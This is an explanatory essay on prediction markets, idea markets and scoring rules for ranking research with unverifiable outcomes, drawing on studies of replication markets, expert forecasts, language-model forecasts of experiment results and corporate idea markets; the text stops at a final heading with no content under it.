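# Prediction and idea markets for ranking research whose results cannot be checked

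## What does a prediction market need, and what is missing when research cannot be checked?

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out depending on a stated outcome, so anyone can read the price as a probability. Universities, companies and betting firms have run such markets on elections, sales figures and film awards, often with good results. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Robin Hanson, 2003) reports that the Iowa Electronic Market predicted US presidential elections better than major opinion polls in about three-quarters of comparisons. Some economists and computer scientists have wanted to use these markets to learn which scientific claims are true and which lines of research deserve funding.

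A prediction market on an election can settle every contract by the vote count, which comes on a known day. Research often produces no comparable result. A study can show that a method works in one setting without showing whether the research direction was worth ten years of funding, and many proposals never become studies. AI safety is a hard case because the value of a research agenda (a programme of related projects built on one view of the problem and how to solve it) may be testable only on AI systems that nobody has built yet. An outcome is unverifiable if nobody will observe it, or if observing it would come too late or cost too much to determine the payments. A market that ranks proposals with unverifiable outcomes has to pay its traders according to something other than those outcomes.

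### From contract to price to payment

Hanson's 1992 essay *Idea Futures* described a coupon that a bank would exchange for $1 if a person landed on Mars by 2020. Suppose the coupon trades at 23 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects 40 cents from each coupon, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 10% sells. The price settles where nobody wants to risk more money on moving it, and at 23 cents it represents a rough consensus that the chance is about 23%. When the date arrives, the bank pays either $1 or nothing. This last step, which fixes what a market's contracts pay, is called resolution.

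The bank takes no risk because it issues coupons only in pairs and charges $1 for each pair. One coupon pays $1 if the landing happens, and the other pays $1 if it does not. A trader who wants one side of the bet keeps that coupon and sells the other.

Many traders sell before a market resolves. A speculator who buys at 23 cents and sells at 35 can make her profit years before the outcome is known. But the person who paid 35 cents bought a claim on the final dollar, or the chance to resell that claim, and if the market can never resolve, the last holder has nothing to collect. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) states the current form of the requirement, which is that the public must be able to observe and verify the outcome at a specific future date, independently of the market.

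A market also needs people willing to trade. If one person knows something about a question and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, no sensible person will bet against her, and her information stays private. Hanson called this the thin market problem. His solution was to have a sponsor pay for the information, using a formula that statisticians had developed decades earlier for questioning a single forecaster.

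### Why honesty pays under a scoring rule

A payment rule that looks fair can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60%. She reports a probability of rain, q, and her employer pays her q dollars if it rains and 1 − q dollars if it stays dry. If she honestly reports 0.6, she expects to earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 dollars, or 52 cents. If she reports 1, she expects to earn 60 cents.

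A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting her true probability. Glenn Brier published one in 1950, based on squares, and I. J. Good published the logarithmic rule in 1952. Under Good's rule the forecaster receives a multiple of ln q if the event happens and the same multiple of ln(1 − q) if it does not, plus a fixed sum to make taking part worthwhile. If her true belief is p, her expected score is

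p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative when q is above p. She therefore earns less on average if she reports anything other than p.

A scoring rule gives one number per person, and a sponsor who questions twenty people has twenty numbers to reconcile. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out a way round this. A market scoring rule keeps one public forecast, lets anyone change it, and pays each trader for the improvement over the previous trader's forecast. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from q to q' receives

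- b × ln(q'/q) if the event happens, and
- b × ln((1 − q')/(1 − q)) if it does not,

where b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. Take b = $100 and a public forecast of 0.3. Ann believes that the true chance is 0.6. Her prospects depend on how far she moves the forecast:

| Ann moves 0.3 to | If the event happens | If it does not | Ann's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +$51.08 | −$33.65 | +$17.19 |
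| 0.6 | +$69.31 | −$55.96 | +$19.20 |
| 0.8 | +$98.08 | −$125.28 | +$8.74 |
| 0.9 | +$109.86 | −$194.59 | −$11.92 |

Ann does best by moving the probability to 0.6, which is what she believes. She gains about $69 if the event happens and loses about $56 if it doesn't. She could make the same trade by buying about 125 contracts, each worth $1 if the event happens, from an automated seller whose price rises from 30 to 60 cents as she buys. She spends about $56 in total. If the event happens, she collects about $125, for a profit of $69.

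Now suppose Ben thinks Ann raised the forecast too far and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. If the event happens, he loses $18, Ann still gets her $69, and the sponsor loses $51, the same amount a single trader would have received for moving the forecast straight from 0.3 to 0.5. The intermediate steps always cancel, so the sponsor's cost depends only on where the forecast starts and ends. With b = $100 and an opening forecast of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, about $69, however many people trade. Someone who knows something can also trade even if nobody else will take the other side.

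The guarantee of honesty holds only if traders care about expected money and have no other stake in the answer, unlike a researcher whose grant depends on the price. Repeated trading adds another condition, because a trader who plans to come back might bluff first and correct the price later at a profit. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that the known guarantee for ordinary markets covers cases in which traders' private pieces of information are independent of one another given the outcome.

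### Early bets on science

Wagers on scientific claims are much older than this mathematics. Around 1651, chemical physicians, whom the established doctors kept out of the British medical schools, challenged their rivals to a trial. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients with fevers and pleurisies by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins.

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) retold that challenge and proposed to make it an institution. He complained that academic life rewards people for being popular with insiders, whether or not they turn out to be right. He imagined betting markets on most disputed scientific questions, with journalists quoting the odds as the current consensus and funding agencies subsidising the questions they wanted answered. He called the scheme "idea futures", but it is a prediction market because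 the contracts pay according to a verdict on a claim. In an idea market, people trade proposals as shares, usually for a payment based on a closing price or a panel's rating.

Hanson's leading example was continental drift. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, and geologists generally accepted it only decades later. Hanson suggested that with idea futures, Wegener could have opened a market on the theory, which a body of geologists would judge in a century, and offered a token bet at odds implying a 20% chance that they would find him right. To lower that figure, his critics would have had to bet money against him, not just ignore or ridicule him.

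The Simply Statistics blog post *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that the only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to run an experiment, and few people betting on it will have run one. Hanson gave a partial answer in 1990 with an invented story in which a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement and keeps the result secret while it buys contracts. It then publishes, persuades other physicists and sells for a profit of $400,000, so the market pays for the experiment. But the laboratory's return depends on convincing other traders, who have a reason to be convinced only because the question will eventually be settled.

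Gambling law mostly kept the idea from being tried, since by Hanson's account only Britain allowed such bets in 1990, but small versions followed. In 2004, the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine *New Scientist* offered odds on five breakthroughs arriving by 2010 (Marginal Revolution, *Gambling on Science*, 2005). IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded SciCast, a science and technology market that Hanson (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, expected to carry about 1,000 claims at a time. A bar conversation about the 1990 paper also led to a market on whether psychology findings would replicate, according to the account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015).

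Public prediction markets have since become very large, but they have not grown much in this direction. Asterisk (2026) attributed roughly 90% of trading volume on Kalshi, one of the two large platforms, to sports.

### Why a research direction may have no usable outcome

Wegener's claim that the continents moved was either true or false. Hanson's 1990 paper depends on the expectation that informed opinion on such claims will converge given enough evidence and study, though he admitted that somebody ought to test this on a random sample of old controversies. "This direction deserves funding" is a different sort of claim, and it can fail to resolve for several unrelated reasons.

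The value of research may be vague, so two judges can agree on every experimental result a programme produced and still disagree about whether the programme was important. Hanson's design let judges declare a question too vague to decide, and traders' bets were conditional on that not happening. This works if judges can decide nearly all questions. He also held that a person who thinks a wrong idea will inspire something interesting should bet on that. Such questions are often the ones that matter to a funder, but Hanson conceded that they "will be harder to judge".

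Sometimes a project's value is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, and only one of those worlds ever exists. *Idea Futures* contains an invented story that shows the problem. A graduate student called Pat has an idea about detecting neutrinos, opens a market on it and is eventually proved right. Meanwhile, someone in Peru has published the same idea in an obscure journal. The contracts settle on whether the idea is true, which doesn't measure what physics would have lost if Pat had done something else.

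Delay seems to be a milder problem, though it gets worse over longer periods. Hanson pointed out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without expecting to live to ninety, because they can sell at any time. He estimated that the price of a contract on a question that takes ten years to resolve would move by about 1.5% a day, much like a share price. He was less optimistic about longer periods, because information arrives slowly. Traders then earn little by being right early, and a stubborn trader can hold a price in the wrong place in the hope that others will give up first. Tying up money also has a cost. If the stakes earn nothing while other investments return 5% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in twenty years is worth about 38 cents today, and anyone who reads that price as a probability would mistake a certainty for a long shot. Hanson proposed holding the stakes in shares or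 bonds, which makes up for the lost interest but not for the shortage of feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the forecasting of existential risk as a field of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

In other cases the research could be checked, but the check costs more than anyone will pay. A full replication, or a panel of specialists reading for a month, can cost far more than the sums at stake in a small market. Hanson proposed an "audit lottery" for this problem. Suppose that traders have staked $10 and the judge charges $5, but the rules let the judge take at most 10% of the stakes, or $1. The market gambles its $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, 10% of the $50 pays the judge and every contract is worth more than before. If it loses, the contracts are worthless and nobody needs a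 verdict. Expected payments stay roughly the same, so honest trading still makes sense on average. Hanson acknowledged that people dislike such gambles once the prizes grow large.

Last, the project may never happen. If a funder picks five proposals out of fifty, nobody will learn how the other forty-five would have gone. A contract can return everyone's money if the project does not run, but then traders earn the same on those forty-five whether they judged them well or badly. The problem gets worse in a decision market, where each option has its own market and the prices determine which option the funder takes.

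Waiting deals with delay, and a larger budget or a lottery deals with expense, but none of these helps when a claim is vague, when there is no counterfactual to compare against, or when nobody ran the experiment. Hanson's general reply to such worries was that "subjects that are difficult for bets are also difficult for other approaches", including peer review. That comparison is fair, but a market may still handle the difficulty less well than a committee, because its traders' income depends on whatever finally settles the contracts, and they will study that closely.

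### What could settle the contracts instead

Proposals for replacing the outcome fall into four groups. The market can pay on its own price, so that a share in a proposal is worth its market price at the close. It can pay on other people's reports, as in reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) designed this method, in *Reciprocal Scoring*, for questions nobody can answer. The market can also pay on the later verdict of a judge who has studied the question more than any trader could. Or it can pay on a proxy metric, a checkable measure such as citations, used in place of research value.

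All four change what an honest trader has reason to report. Suppose the contracts pay a fraction r of a dollar, where r is a judge's rating or another forecaster's probability. Srinivasan and colleagues show that, under the logarithmic rule, the trader's most profitable forecast is then her expectation of r, whatever she believes about the research. In the earlier example, Ann finds the forecast at 0.3 and believes it should be 0.6. If she expects the judge to say 0.4, moving the forecast to 0.6 loses her $5.85 on average, and moving it to 0.4 earns her $2.26. The rule is still proper, but it now rewards an honest forecast of the judge's rating.

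The same substitution occurs in a live market on AI. Kalshi runs weekly contracts on which AI models are best and settles them by the rankings of Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers. Asterisk reports that AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure. A trader in those contracts does well by forecasting the votes, so her knowledge of the models helps only to the extent that voters will notice the same things.

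The quality of a substitute therefore depends on how closely it tracks the value the funder cares about and whether traders can manipulate it.

### Finding proposals and ranking them

A scoring rule can rank proposals already on the list, but it doesn't help find new ones. It rewards people for moving a probability, not for thinking of a proposal and writing it down.

In Hanson's story, Pat spends $340 before anyone has bet against him: $100 for a judging group to confirm that his claim is precise enough, $20 for the bank to issue coupons, $20 for a computer market and $200 to fund the automated trader. He ends with a profit of $700,000 on $20,000 of bets, and a professor who joined in late becomes the celebrated discoverer. Pat profits because he was right about something that physicists could test and because he held on to his coupons for years. A student with an equally good idea that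 nobody could test would have spent the same $340 and shown the idea to everyone, with no date set for a verdict.

Hanson suggested in 1990 that whoever worded a claim might collect a small royalty on trades in it, which would favour clear and interesting questions. He also worried that constant challenges to bet would stop people from voicing wild ideas. He hoped people would keep distinguishing between offering an idea for consideration and insisting that it is true, and would expect bets only from those who insist. Most new research proposals are still ideas offered for consideration.

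## Do bets on research predict results that can be checked?

No payment rule can extract knowledge that traders don't have. If scientists forecast badly when a result is coming, they are unlikely to do better when none is, so the accuracy of markets that did settle is a rough upper limit on the accuracy of markets that can't. Most of the evidence comes from replications, in which a new team repeats a published study with fresh data to check the finding.

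### Markets on replications

Anna Dreber and colleagues reported a market of this kind in 2015, on a project repeating studies from leading psychology journals. Colin Camerer and colleagues followed with markets on economics experiments in 2016 and on social science papers from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. A fourth market covered Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 psychology studies. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) describe the design that all four shared in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes…*. Each trader got $50 or $100 to bet with and detailed information about the original study and the planned replication. For ten days to two weeks, traders bought and sold contracts that paid $1 if the finding replicated. A finding usually counted as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical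 significance.

Traders also answered a survey before the market opened, giving their own probability for each finding. Their answers show what a funder could have learned by asking them directly instead of running a market.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) added a fifth market in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. It covered well-known findings that a team of students and early-career researchers at the University of Hong Kong was trying to replicate. The last column of the table gives the correlation between market prices and results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

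| Source of the findings | Findings with a result | Traders | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 41 | 47, then 45 | 0.42 |
| Economics journals, 2011–2014 | 18 | 97 | 0.30 |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 114 and 92, in two groups | 0.84 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 78 | 0.76 |
| Classic social psychology and decision making | 28 | 64, then 50 | 0.43 |

The correlations vary widely, as expected with so few findings in each market. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the first four markets and concluded that researchers have information about which findings will replicate. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the four markets correctly predicted 76 of 104 findings (73%). Guessing would get about half of them right. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision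 market*, a project that used market prices to choose which studies to repeat, puts the usual replication rate at around 50%.

The surveys did nearly as well. They were right about 68 of 103 findings, or 66%, and in the pooled data their correlation with the results was 0.56, against 0.58 for the markets. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a wider gap in correlation, 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily and the team had not preregistered its analysis. Larger stakes might increase the markets' advantage. But Asterisk found that on the big public platforms, heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, far longer than any of these research markets.

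Traders and survey respondents both overestimated the replication rate, by 14 percentage points in the pooled markets and 12 in the surveys. In the Hong Kong project, the markets predicted that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did.

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its organisers sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers and tried to replicate findings from 164 of the papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme's prediction markets were right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for repliCATS, a method in which small groups hold a structured discussion of a claim before judging it. Both figures are somewhat favourable because each uses the metric on which that method did best. SCORE also tested three automated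 methods, including a market of trading bots, and none predicted replications consistently.

People who read a social science paper carefully can predict much better than chance whether it will replicate. Trading improves their predictions a little, but most of the value seems to come from asking informed people.

### Markets on new experiments

Viganola and colleagues tested whether this skill extends to experiments that nobody has run before. DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme was preparing to test theories about what motivates groups to innovate, using an online game called Boomtown. They opened markets on 22 of the hypotheses, with an automated seller of the kind Hanson designed. A hypothesis would count as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under the null hypothesis. They hoped for at least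 50 traders and got 39, most of them academic researchers.

The data supported six of the 22 hypotheses. The final prices implied an average chance of 58%, more than twice the true rate, and were on the right side of 50% for only 11 hypotheses. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 16. The final prices have a Brier score (mean squared error, where lower is better) of about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question.

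A funder who only needs a ranking could overlook the optimism, because raising every price by the same amount doesn't change the order. The market does less badly at ranking. In 67 of the 96 possible pairings of a supported hypothesis with an unsupported one (70%), the supported one had the higher final price. The survey averages ranked 57 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, and chance would give 48. But only six hypotheses were supported, which is too few to settle anything. The rank correlations are 0.31 for the market and 0.14 for the survey, and neither differs significantly from zero. The market's correlation is also close to the 0.30 from the economics replications, so the Boomtown result doesn't prove that new experiments are harder to forecast.

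When Viganola and colleagues replaced the final price with the average price over the second half of the trading period, the market's correlation rose to 0.48. The last few trades may have added more noise than information, which matters for markets that pay out on a closing price.

### Why a replication is easier to forecast

Replications are still probably easier to predict, partly because they have a track record. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) report that 151 of the 274 claims tested in the SCORE replications held up, or 55%. A trader who knows nothing about a particular study can start from that figure. The Boomtown traders had no such figure, and their starting assumptions were far too optimistic. Without settled cases, nobody can find out what fraction of new research directions are worth funding.

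A replication also tests a fixed claim that already has evidence. Traders can look up the original p-value, which Viganola and colleagues call an important predictor of whether a finding replicates. Statistical models can produce such forecasts without traders, and *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* uses market prices from the economics and *Nature* and *Science* projects as a benchmark for them. An untested idea has no p-value, and the people working on it will probably change it as they go.

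A replication gives a yes-or-no result only because somebody chose a definition of success beforehand. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The organisers of a replication market can pick one definition and announce it before trading starts. But for a question like "was this direction worth funding?", agreeing on a definition is most of the difficulty.

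Experts can sometimes forecast new results well. Viganola and colleagues mention a separate project in which researchers took a survey with money at stake and predicted effect sizes in new studies with a correlation of 0.71. These researchers were still predicting a measured number from a fully specified experiment.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

A funder reading proposals has less information than the Boomtown traders, who knew exactly what the experiment would be. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much experts' opinions of an idea change after someone carries it out.

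Si and colleagues started with 43 ideas, mostly for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Experts had already rated all the ideas without knowing who wrote them. The team then assigned each idea at random to a researcher with relevant interests, who spent about 100 hours implementing it and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, rated the finished projects on similar ten-point scales.

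| Average score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Before execution, experts clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards the order reversed, although the new difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so ideas from current systems may not show the same drop.

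A ranking depends on whether the ideas that looked best beforehand also came out best, which the averages don't show. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. It was −0.32 for how exciting an AI idea seemed. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. The 95% range for the human ideas runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so expert ratings might be moderately useful or no use at all.

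The reviewers' comments help explain the weak relationship. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One of them warned that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the method might turn out to be useless. After execution, reviewers considered the results and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures, which almost nobody had mentioned earlier. For six AI ideas, the researchers had replaced the planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those ideas out did not change the main finding.

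The experiment may understate what experts know, because both sets of scores are averages of a few people's opinions, and random disagreement among reviewers pulls any correlation towards zero. It also does not show whether people would have looked harder for flaws if they had bet money on the outcome.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on more of the benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 difficult pairs. The majority view of the five was right on 22 of them (48.9%). With only 45 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. But they knew the areas they were judging, and most had published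 on their assigned topic.

Taking only the best forecaster on each topic raises the score to 60%, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues chose those forecasters by their results on the same 45 pairs. A prediction market should still benefit from such differences between forecasters, since people who know more can bet more, but only if they can tell when they know more.

Some evidence suggests that bets on research can predict results that can be checked. *SciPredict* (2026), a test built on experiments in the natural sciences, found that human experts predicted the outcome correctly only about 20% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought were unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they thought highly predictable. A survey that averages everyone's answer to every question makes little use of the experts' ability to tell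 which outcomes they can predict. A market can use it, because traders choose which questions to bet on and how much to stake.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models have improved at this quickly. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, compared with 22 for the experts on the same pairs. On a larger set of 1,585 pairs, it was right about 77% of the time.

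Without the extra training, leading models of the time scored close to 50%. Wen and colleagues presented each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%, so the models may have had a little predictive ability even without the extra training.

The trained system's most relevant test used unpublished ideas, including AI-generated ones. Wen and colleagues tested it on 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, taken from the execution study by Si and colleagues. The system predicted 21 of them correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system can also predict results for unpublished work.

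Later studies suggest the same. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of the pairs predicted which idea did better in 77.1% of the test pairs, while GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, was right in 61.1%.

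By October 2026, leading models could do something similar with no special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the score of a machine learning program. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual results (R² = 0.49). It was worse at predicting the size of changes and, like every other model, underestimated large ones. Performance also depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, and someone reading a single forecast would have had little way of knowing whether it came from a task the model predicted well.

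The 82% probably overstates how well a model would sort real proposals. In half the cases, Bansal and colleagues had asked the proposing models for changes that would make the score worse. It may be easier for a model to tell an attempt to improve a program from an attempt to weaken it than to choose between two attempts to improve it.

In a related test, participants chose experiments instead of forecasting their results. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight machine learning problems and the same limited computing time. Each participant proposed experiments, read the results and proposed more, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Each model was then compared with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed, on average, less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score (a factor of 2.3, with a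 range from 1.15 to 4.37).

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results. Their tasks fix the problem in advance, so they don't test the ability to pick problems, which a funder ranking proposals needs most. They also chose tasks that are easy to verify and return results quickly, and nearly every success in this area also involved tasks with these properties. The trained models learned from thousands of comparisons whose winners were known, and nobody can collect such comparisons for research directions whose worth never becomes clear.

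### How much knowledge is there to collect?

Bansal and colleagues use a simple model that helps compare these numbers. Suppose forecasts and true values both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. A funder who picks the top-ranked proposal then gets, on average, a fraction r of the gain from picking the best one, with both gains measured from the average proposal. The funder would get a little over half of the available gain with a correlation of 0.58, as in the pooled replication markets, a little under a third with the Boomtown market's 0.31, and about a sixth with the 0.16 for expert ratings of human ideas, though the true figure for those ratings might be zero. Replications and hypothesis tests have yes-or-no results, which don't follow bell curves, so these fractions are only a rough guide.

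Even a small fraction can be worth having, because forecasts are cheap. The Boomtown traders had less than $2,000 in total to bet on 22 hypotheses. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or nearly $2,700 for a typical project, before the cost of computing and reviews. A funder who would otherwise choose at random could buy a ranking for less than the price of one small project and expect to choose somewhat better.

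When outcomes cannot be checked, the correlation is likely to fall further, because the market has to pay out on a substitute. Suppose prices have a correlation of 0.6 with a judge's later ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with the research's worth. If traders know nothing about that worth beyond what helps them predict the judge, the correlation between prices and worth is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. An experiment can measure the correlation between prices and ratings, but nobody can measure the correlation between ratings and worth for research whose worth stays hidden.

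The SCORE results are a reason not to assume the second number is high. The programme checked whether findings could be replicated with new data, whether the original analysis could be reproduced, and whether other reasonable analyses gave the same answer. All three are signs of good research, yet the Center for Open Science reports that such measures were only weakly related to one another. A market that ranked papers well on one measure could rank them badly on another, and the worth of a whole research direction differs more from any of these measures than they do from each other.

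The use of forecasts is therefore best supported for narrow questions about a proposal, such as whether the pilot result it relies on would replicate or whether its method would beat a named alternative. There is no direct evidence yet that traders know anything useful about whether the research direction is worth pursuing.

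## Do markets that pay out on their own prices pick good ideas?

Companies face a version of the funder's problem when they choose which new products to develop. They never build most of the ideas their employees suggest, and the few they do build can take ten years to reach customers. Since the mid-2000s, some companies have run idea markets for employees' proposals. Preference markets are closely related, but in those only the organisers choose the options. Buckley and McDonagh (2014), in *Ideas Markets*, searched for research on idea markets and found only 20 articles. Half of them described particular markets, nearly all inside companies.

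### From suggestion to share

*Sourcing, Filtering, and Evaluating New Product Ideas*, by Soukhoroukova, Spann and Skiera, describes one of the best documented idea markets, which ran for 36 days at a large technology company that sells mostly to other businesses. Employees submitted short descriptions of their ideas, which had to be new to both the company and the market. For the next seven days, other employees could order shares in an idea for £5 each in play money. If the orders reached a threshold, shares in the idea began trading. Otherwise, the idea dropped out.

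The threshold rose from £20,000 to £40,000 as more people joined. Each person could order at most £4,000 worth of one idea, so an idea needed at least five backers early on and ten later. Listed shares opened at £5, and an automated rule adjusted the price as people bought and sold. At the end, each share paid out in play money, and the ten traders with the most valuable portfolios received real prizes worth $3,000 in total.

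General Electric ran a smaller market for one of its energy businesses in 2006, the fourth of ten such markets at the company. Spears, LaComb and colleagues (2009) report in *Examining Trader Behavior in Idea Markets* that a review team admitted 32 of the 54 ideas employees submitted. The organisers had put in eight more to get trading started. Each participant received $3,000 in play money and 15 free shares of every idea, so people who disliked an idea had shares to sell. In an earlier market, participants could sell shares they did not own, but many found this confusing.

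Much of the ranking happens before trading starts, and a good proposal that fails at this stage never gets a price. At the technology company, 152 of the 252 submitted ideas never attracted enough orders to start trading, and at General Electric a committee rejected two in five.

### What a share pays

If a product will soon be on sale, an ordinary prediction market can pay shareholders according to its sales, for example $1 per share for every 1,000 units sold in the first three months. Neither company could wait for sales figures, so each needed another way to set payouts.

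The simplest substitute is the market's own closing price. Dahan, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Securities Trading of Concepts (STOC)*, ran eleven experiments on product ideas, starting at MIT in 2000. In the first eight, they paid traders based on the closing price. In the last three, held at UCLA in 2009, they used the volume-weighted average price, the average price of all shares traded. General Electric used the same kind of average but counted only the last five days of trading.

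Soukhoroukova and colleagues decided not to base payouts on market prices because they expected traders to copy one another. They also considered a proxy metric, such as the number of search results for a technology, but traders could have looked that up. Instead, a committee of four outsiders set the payouts: two research directors, a strategy consultant and the head of a venture capital company. If the committee estimated that a technology would influence 40% of the company's revenue in ten years, a share in it paid £40.

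| Payment rule | Where organisers used it | What a trader needs to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing price | First eight product experiments | The last price |
| Average price of all trades | Last three product experiments, at UCLA | The typical price |
| Average price over the last five days | General Electric | Prices near the end |
| Expert rating | The technology company | Four people's opinions |
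| Sales | Ordinary prediction markets | What customers will buy |

Buckley and McDonagh found little empirical work comparing these rules. Dahan and colleagues come closest. They checked which summary of the price histories from five of their markets best matched other data on the same products, and the volume-weighted average did better than the closing price. But they compared these summaries after trading had finished, and traders might have behaved differently under a different payment rule.

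### What the prices agreed with

The highest-priced ideas in an idea market are not necessarily the best ones, even if the prices match a survey or managers like the result. The studies differ a lot in what they used for comparison.

Most of the eleven product markets had between 28 and about 60 traders, mainly business students, and each lasted less than an hour. Traders' prices for bicycle pump designs closely matched the results of a survey done several years earlier on the other side of the United States. Prices for laptop bags were compared with sales in a simulated shop where 330 students could spend real money. The prices matched those sales well when traders saw pictures of the bags, but not when they saw a table of features.

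Only the experiments on cars used real sales figures. Four groups traded shares in eight models, and Dahan and colleagues then collected six years of sales data. The market prices agreed strongly with a survey of which cars people liked, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.97, but they did not predict sales. The one market that drew traders' attention to what the cars cost did best, with a correlation of 0.52, and surveys that took cost into account scored between 0.42 and 0.63. None of these correlations with sales is statistically significant, because with only eight cars a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7. The experiment therefore can't show that surveys beat markets, but it does show that market prices can agree closely with a survey while both leave out something that matters to buyers.

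Dahan and colleagues think the traders judged which cars people would like and ignored whether people would pay for them. Reviewers of research proposals can make a similar mistake. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, reviewers of untried ideas often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did.

The only check on General Electric's market was a survey of the participants. They were very positive about the quality of the ideas but gave mixed answers on whether the market had ranked the ideas well. Of the 1,236 employees the company invited, 110 traded.

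The technology company had far more activity, with 576 people from 17 countries logging in and more than 36,000 trades. Soukhoroukova and colleagues compared the final prices with the committee's ratings in each of three categories:

| Category | Ideas from employees that reached the market | Correlation with the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New technologies | 22 | 0.10 |
| Ideas for one type of product | 21 | 0.36 |
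| Other product and business ideas | 57 | 0.47 |

Only the last correlation is clearly different from zero. These results are weak for a market that paid traders to predict this committee, though the committee was hard to predict. In the first two categories, its members' estimates for a typical idea varied by more than the average estimate, so even traders who understood the ideas perfectly could not have matched the committee's ratings closely.

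The company gave the market's project team an award, and 84% of the 25 senior managers surveyed said they would recommend idea markets to other companies. But when asked whether the market reliably predicted commercial success, the same managers averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, which is not significantly above the midpoint. The company was developing several of the ideas but kept the details secret, so nobody outside it knows how they sold.

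The evidence from both company markets is stronger for collecting ideas than for ranking them. At the technology company, people who had submitted ideas estimated, on average, about a 25% chance that they would have suggested them without the market. These estimates are self-reported, but the market plausibly did prompt extra submissions. Neither company ranked the same ideas by another method, so a simple vote might have produced an equally good list.

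### Guessing what other people will pay

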